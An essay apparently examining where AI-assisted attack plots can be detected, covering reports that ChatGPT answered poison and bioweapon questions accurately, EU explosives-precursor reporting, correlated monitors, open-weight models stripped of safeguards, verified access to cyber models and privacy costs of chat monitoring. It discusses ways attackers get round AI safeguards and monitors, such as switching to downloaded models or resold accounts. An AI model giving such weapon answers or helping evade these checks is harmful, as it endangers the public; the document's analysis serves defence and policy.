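In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, writes that OpenAI told the newspaper most of the questions were about poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the chats and judged some of the answers accurate. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that employees thought a high school biology student could follow some of the answers.

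OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities. The law did not require it to, and the company said it refers such queries when it considers them a credible real-world danger. Pearl dates the queries to summer 2025 and The Decoder to the period since then, so it isn't clear how many came in any one month.

Hundreds of accounts are few enough for specialists to review each one properly. Many of the users were probably curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot, so giving the police all their names would have created a great deal of work and put many harmless people under suspicion. But suspending an account treats a curious teenager the same as a would-be poisoner, and nobody then finds out whether the user was dangerous.

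A second signal could help. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask such questions means harm, and that those who do are 100 times as likely as the rest to attempt a suspicious purchase. Someone who asked the question and then attempted the purchase would have about a 9% chance of meaning harm, compared with 0.1% for someone who only asked. Police could reasonably look into a 9% chance. But a single authority would need to receive both reports to notice the combination.

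The newspaper also reported that executives had told staff the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. That is a reasonable concern, but a company that answers more borderline questions has more reason to monitor who is asking them.

### Suppliers of regulated goods

Sellers of certain chemicals in the European Union have a much clearer duty than AI companies. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers explosives precursors, which are substances that have ordinary uses but can also be made into explosives. The rules have applied since February 2021, according to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019).

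The public may not buy the most sensitive of these products unless a member state has set up a licensing system. The licensing authority must consider whether the applicant needs the product, how they will store it and whether they have a criminal record. When a business wants to buy, the seller must ask for proof of identity, details of the business and the intended use, and judge whether that use fits the business. The seller keeps the information for 18 months.

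Sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious, even if they refuse the sale. Every member state must run a contact point that takes reports day and night. A transaction is suspicious if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the buyer intends to make explosives illegally. This is a lower threshold than OpenAI's, which requires the company to believe that an attack is imminent before it calls the police.

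An early purchase would leave police time to respond. In the original invented plot, acquiring the means took 20 days and the approach took five. If a seller became suspicious on the first day of acquisition and took the full 24 hours to report it, police would have 24 days left, enough for a ten-day response but one day too few for a 25-day one. Smith and colleagues' dates show that some real purchases come too late even for the ten-day response.

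False alarms are easier to limit at the point of sale than in chats, because few people buy the listed products and the seller can ask what they are for. An attacker who needs one of these products has trouble avoiding the check. Regulation 2019/1148 also requires businesses to report any significant theft or unexplained loss within 24 hours.

But sellers' reports can catch only attacks that need listed goods, and the Pirkkala attacker used a knife. None of the foiled American plots that Strom and colleagues studied was discovered through a purchase, but those plots predate the European rules, so they don't show whether a reporting duty works. The duty also ends once the seller has reported. Member states have to train the police to react in good time, but the regulation sets no deadline, so a warning could still go unused, as the one about Anders Breivik did.

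Checks on synthetic DNA orders have similar strengths, but no comparable duty yet applies to every supplier in the EU.

### Networks under attack

An intruder has to access a network to steal data from it, so the victim's own systems are the hardest monitoring point to avoid. This holds whichever AI model the intruder used and whether or not anyone else was monitoring that model.

Attackers are easier to pick out deep inside a network than at its edge, where strangers routinely scan it. An employee has no reason to open a decoy file that the security team has planted, so a single alarm from that file is strong evidence of an intruder or a program opening files it shouldn't.

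The main problem is time, because attackers with AI can finish some intrusions within hours. A security team that works office hours could miss a whole attack. Defenders can save time by letting software block a suspicious login or disconnect a machine before anyone has investigated. They can usually reverse these steps quickly, so they can tolerate far more false alarms than the police can. The exception is systems such as hospital equipment, where a mistaken shutdown could do serious harm.

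Responsibility is clearer here than at the other points because an organisation has to look after its own network, but it may have no one able to do so overnight. A victim sees only its own part of a campaign, while an AI provider may see the same attacker working on thirty targets.

### Family and bystanders

Relatives, friends and classmates can see things that no company can, such as a change in mood or a new interest in weapons. A plotter can avoid telling anyone, but most of the lone plotters in Gill and colleagues' study had told family or friends.

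People who know the plotter are also better placed to tell a threat from a bad joke, because each is judging one person whose normal behaviour they know rather than screening a billion users.

Nobody has given family and friends the job of watching for an attack. A mother who calls the police may ruin her son's life over a false alarm, and a friend may not know whom to call. The most useful improvement may be to give them someone to call other than armed police, such as a threat assessment team that can talk to the family first.

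AI companies could help by passing some warnings to people who know the user. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user might need additional support. The company described this as help for people who are struggling, not as a way to stop attacks, and a person planning violence could choose not to name anyone. But some people close to violence are in distress, and a friend could respond to the distress without having to decide whether the person is dangerous.

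### Monitors that miss the same people

A second monitor often helps less than people expect, because it can miss the same attackers as the first. If each monitor catches 60% of attackers and they fail independently, together they catch 84%. If they miss exactly the same attackers, together they still catch only 60%.

Most real pairs of monitors fall in between. Suppose half of all attackers are careless, and each monitor has a 90% chance of catching them. The other half are discreet, and each monitor has only a 30% chance. Each monitor still catches 60% of attackers on average. Together they catch 99% of the careless attackers and 51% of the discreet ones, or 75% overall. Most of the attackers the second monitor catches have already been caught by the first.

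Chatbot companies, social networks and forum moderators all rely on the attacker writing something alarming, so all three will miss someone who keeps quiet. A check on purchases relies on what the attacker needs to buy, which stays the same even if they write nothing. Adding a purchase check to a chat monitor is therefore likely to help more than adding a second chat monitor.

AI developers face the same problem with their own safeguards. Zhang compares the usual approach to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but the next one covers them. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* lists four layers: training a model to behave safely, controlling how people can use it, monitoring their use, and making society more resilient. The first three depend on the developer, which loses control of all three at once if it releases an open-weight model.

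### Open-weight models

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't update its filters or take it back, and users can retrain it to remove its safe behaviour, as Zhang notes.

Suppose an AI provider, a supplier and the people around an attacker each have an independent 30% chance of stopping a plot. Together they would stop about 66% of plots. If the attacker switches to an open-weight model and the provider sees nothing, the total falls to 51%. The supplier and the people around the attacker would each need about a 41% chance to bring it back to 66%. In a computer intrusion, there may be no supplier or worried relative, so detection on the victim's network would have to make up the difference.

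Open-weight models make physical steps and defended networks more important as places to catch an attack. A DNA supplier, for example, sees the same order whether the customer planned it with ChatGPT, a downloaded model or a textbook.

How soon this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Zhang cites general estimates of six months to a year, somewhat longer than the gap AISI found in cyber abilities. In some areas the gap has been much smaller. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on practical biology problems.

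Even if unmonitored models lag by only a few months, AI companies can use that time to watch how people misuse a new ability and warn those who will have to defend against it later. A software maker, for example, can fix the flaws that a new model finds before anyone can use an unmonitored model to find them.

Governments could also restrict the release of the most capable open-weight models. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States recognise this as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that no clear procedure exists for using it. It would also have drawbacks, because open release lets many more researchers study the models and keeps a few companies from controlling AI. Restrictions in one country would do little about models from another.

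The use of open-weight models can sometimes be monitored. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which could check for misuse. Attackers also leave traces on other services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* found that they typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and that they rarely limit their activity to one platform.

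### Identity checks for sensitive abilities

AI companies can ask who a user is before giving them access to the abilities that attackers most want. Sellers of regulated chemicals similarly ask buyers for proof of identity and a reason for the purchase.

In April 2026, OpenAI was opening its cyber tools to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)). Anthropic has since widened access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company now offers the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards and is for general use, and as Mythos 5.2, which is for vetted security teams and life scientists.

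Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security work.

| Level | For | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Finding flaws and responding to attacks | Individuals and organisations | None by default |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

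Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live picture of themselves. Organisations must supply their registration details, and those seeking the higher levels must also confirm that they run background checks on staff. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest level. Some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are banned at all three levels.

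OpenAI has two access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and only organisations can apply for Red. Approved users get fewer refusals, but not on every model. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest test, only for organisations with Red access.

An identity check helps intercept attacks in two ways. The company can refuse a request for an attack tool until the person has verified their identity, so it no longer has to guess from a stranger's chat whether the request is legitimate. If a verified user turns out to be dangerous, the police have that person's name.

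But monitoring has to continue after approval. A security tester's ordinary work looks much like an attack, and the important difference is that the target has agreed to it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that credentials can be false, people change jobs and legitimate organisations can have malicious insiders. Accounts can also be stolen, and British officials have seen attackers use illegally resold access. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members of its programme to log in with a physical security key or similar device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

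The checks can also delay honest defenders. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand is making Red Team decisions take longer. Two days is too long for an organisation already under attack, so security teams need to apply before an attack. Small organisations often have the weakest defences, but they may find the requirements hard to meet.

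Identity checks are worth these drawbacks only while the restricted models are clearly better than the ones anyone can download. They delay attackers by roughly the time downloadable models take to catch up, and attackers who are content with an older model don't have to wait.

### Warnings between companies

A ban only keeps a user off the models of the company that imposes it. Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she would use another AI model, and the attacker in the Mexican case used Claude and OpenAI's models for different parts of the work. If the company that bans a user could warn others, they wouldn't have to detect the threat from scratch.

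AI developers have begun to share some warnings. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to tamper with the models or gain unauthorised access to them, and dangerous new abilities (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*). The Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) says the shared information includes serious cyber threats and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the listed categories covers a user who seems to be planning a shooting.

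That gap may be partly deliberate caution, and it is easy to defend either way. Companies can share a description of a new attack method widely because it contains nothing about innocent people, but a list of names could include someone whom one company wrongly flagged. That person could lose access to every major chatbot without knowing why or whom to ask for a correction.

Companies could avoid much of this by sharing methods with one another and sending names only to a public authority. An authority that received reports from several AI companies, chemical sellers and DNA suppliers could also spot anyone named in more than one. It would need a legal basis for keeping the reports and a date for deleting them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) asks governments for clearer rules and protections for companies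 that share responsibly. Protection from lawsuits would encourage sharing, but if it also covered careless reports, wrongly accused people would have no recourse.

### Privacy, wrongful suspicion and people who need help

An AI company has to scan everyone's conversations to find a few people planning violence. In the invented example, reviewers then read the chats of about one user in 92,000. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and crimes, often because they think no one is reading. According to Inshorts, OpenAI's legal team argued for users' privacy when other employees wanted to alert the police more often.

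Companies can limit how much their staff see. OpenAI says its reviewers have restricted access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It is also developing a system that would run automated checks on data stored in a business customer's own infrastructure. These measures reduce the risk that data will leak or that staff will read it out of curiosity.

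A government could take software that finds people planning a massacre and, by changing the list of topics, use it to find people planning a protest. The best protection is a narrow law. The EU's rules on explosives precursors apply to a published list of products and one kind of crime, and a reporting duty for AI companies could be just as specific. A company's internal policy offers less protection, because the company can change it without asking anyone.

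Wrongful suspicion is unavoidable at this scale. In the example, reviewers refer 200 harmless people to the police along with the 720 planners. Stricter reviewers who kept 50% of the true flags and 0.2% of the false ones would refer 450 planners and only 20 harmless people, so 96% of referrals would be right. But the company would then miss 550 planners instead of 280. Referring 180 fewer harmless people would mean missing 270 more planners.

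Whether that is a good exchange depends largely on the kind of visit. A conversation with an unarmed officer and a mental health worker is unpleasant for an innocent person, but an armed raid can kill someone. If the man arrested in Sydney meant nothing by his words, as his lawyer says, a conversation might have settled the matter.

Innocent people also need a way to clear their names. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but users can't appeal a police referral they don't know about. The police could tell people about a referral after closing the case, and delete the record if they found nothing.

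The objection about people seeking help is harder to answer. Someone who is frightened by their own violent thoughts may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a doctor. If they learn that a stranger may read the chat and call the police, they may tell nobody, or turn to a model that doesn't encourage them to get help. Suppose that 100,000 such people use a chatbot and monitoring drives away 10% of them. If the chatbot would have talked one in 1,000 of those out of an attack, monitoring would lead to ten more attacks. If police stopped most of the 720 planners in the example, monitoring would still prevent far more attacks than it caused. But if there were 100 planners instead of 1,000, and police could stop only a few of the 72 whom the company referred, monitoring could cause more attacks than it prevented.

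Companies can reduce this risk by clearly distinguishing thoughts from plans. ChatGPT already directs people in distress to crisis services and encourages them to talk to someone they trust, and most need nothing more. Companies could also say plainly that they don't report people for describing violent feelings, and publish enough about their referrals for users to believe it.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people stop confiding in a chatbot because their chats are monitored. Researchers could ask users who have had violent thoughts whether they know about the monitoring and whether it changed what they wrote. A company could also compare how often users ask for help with such thoughts before and after it announces a new referral policy.
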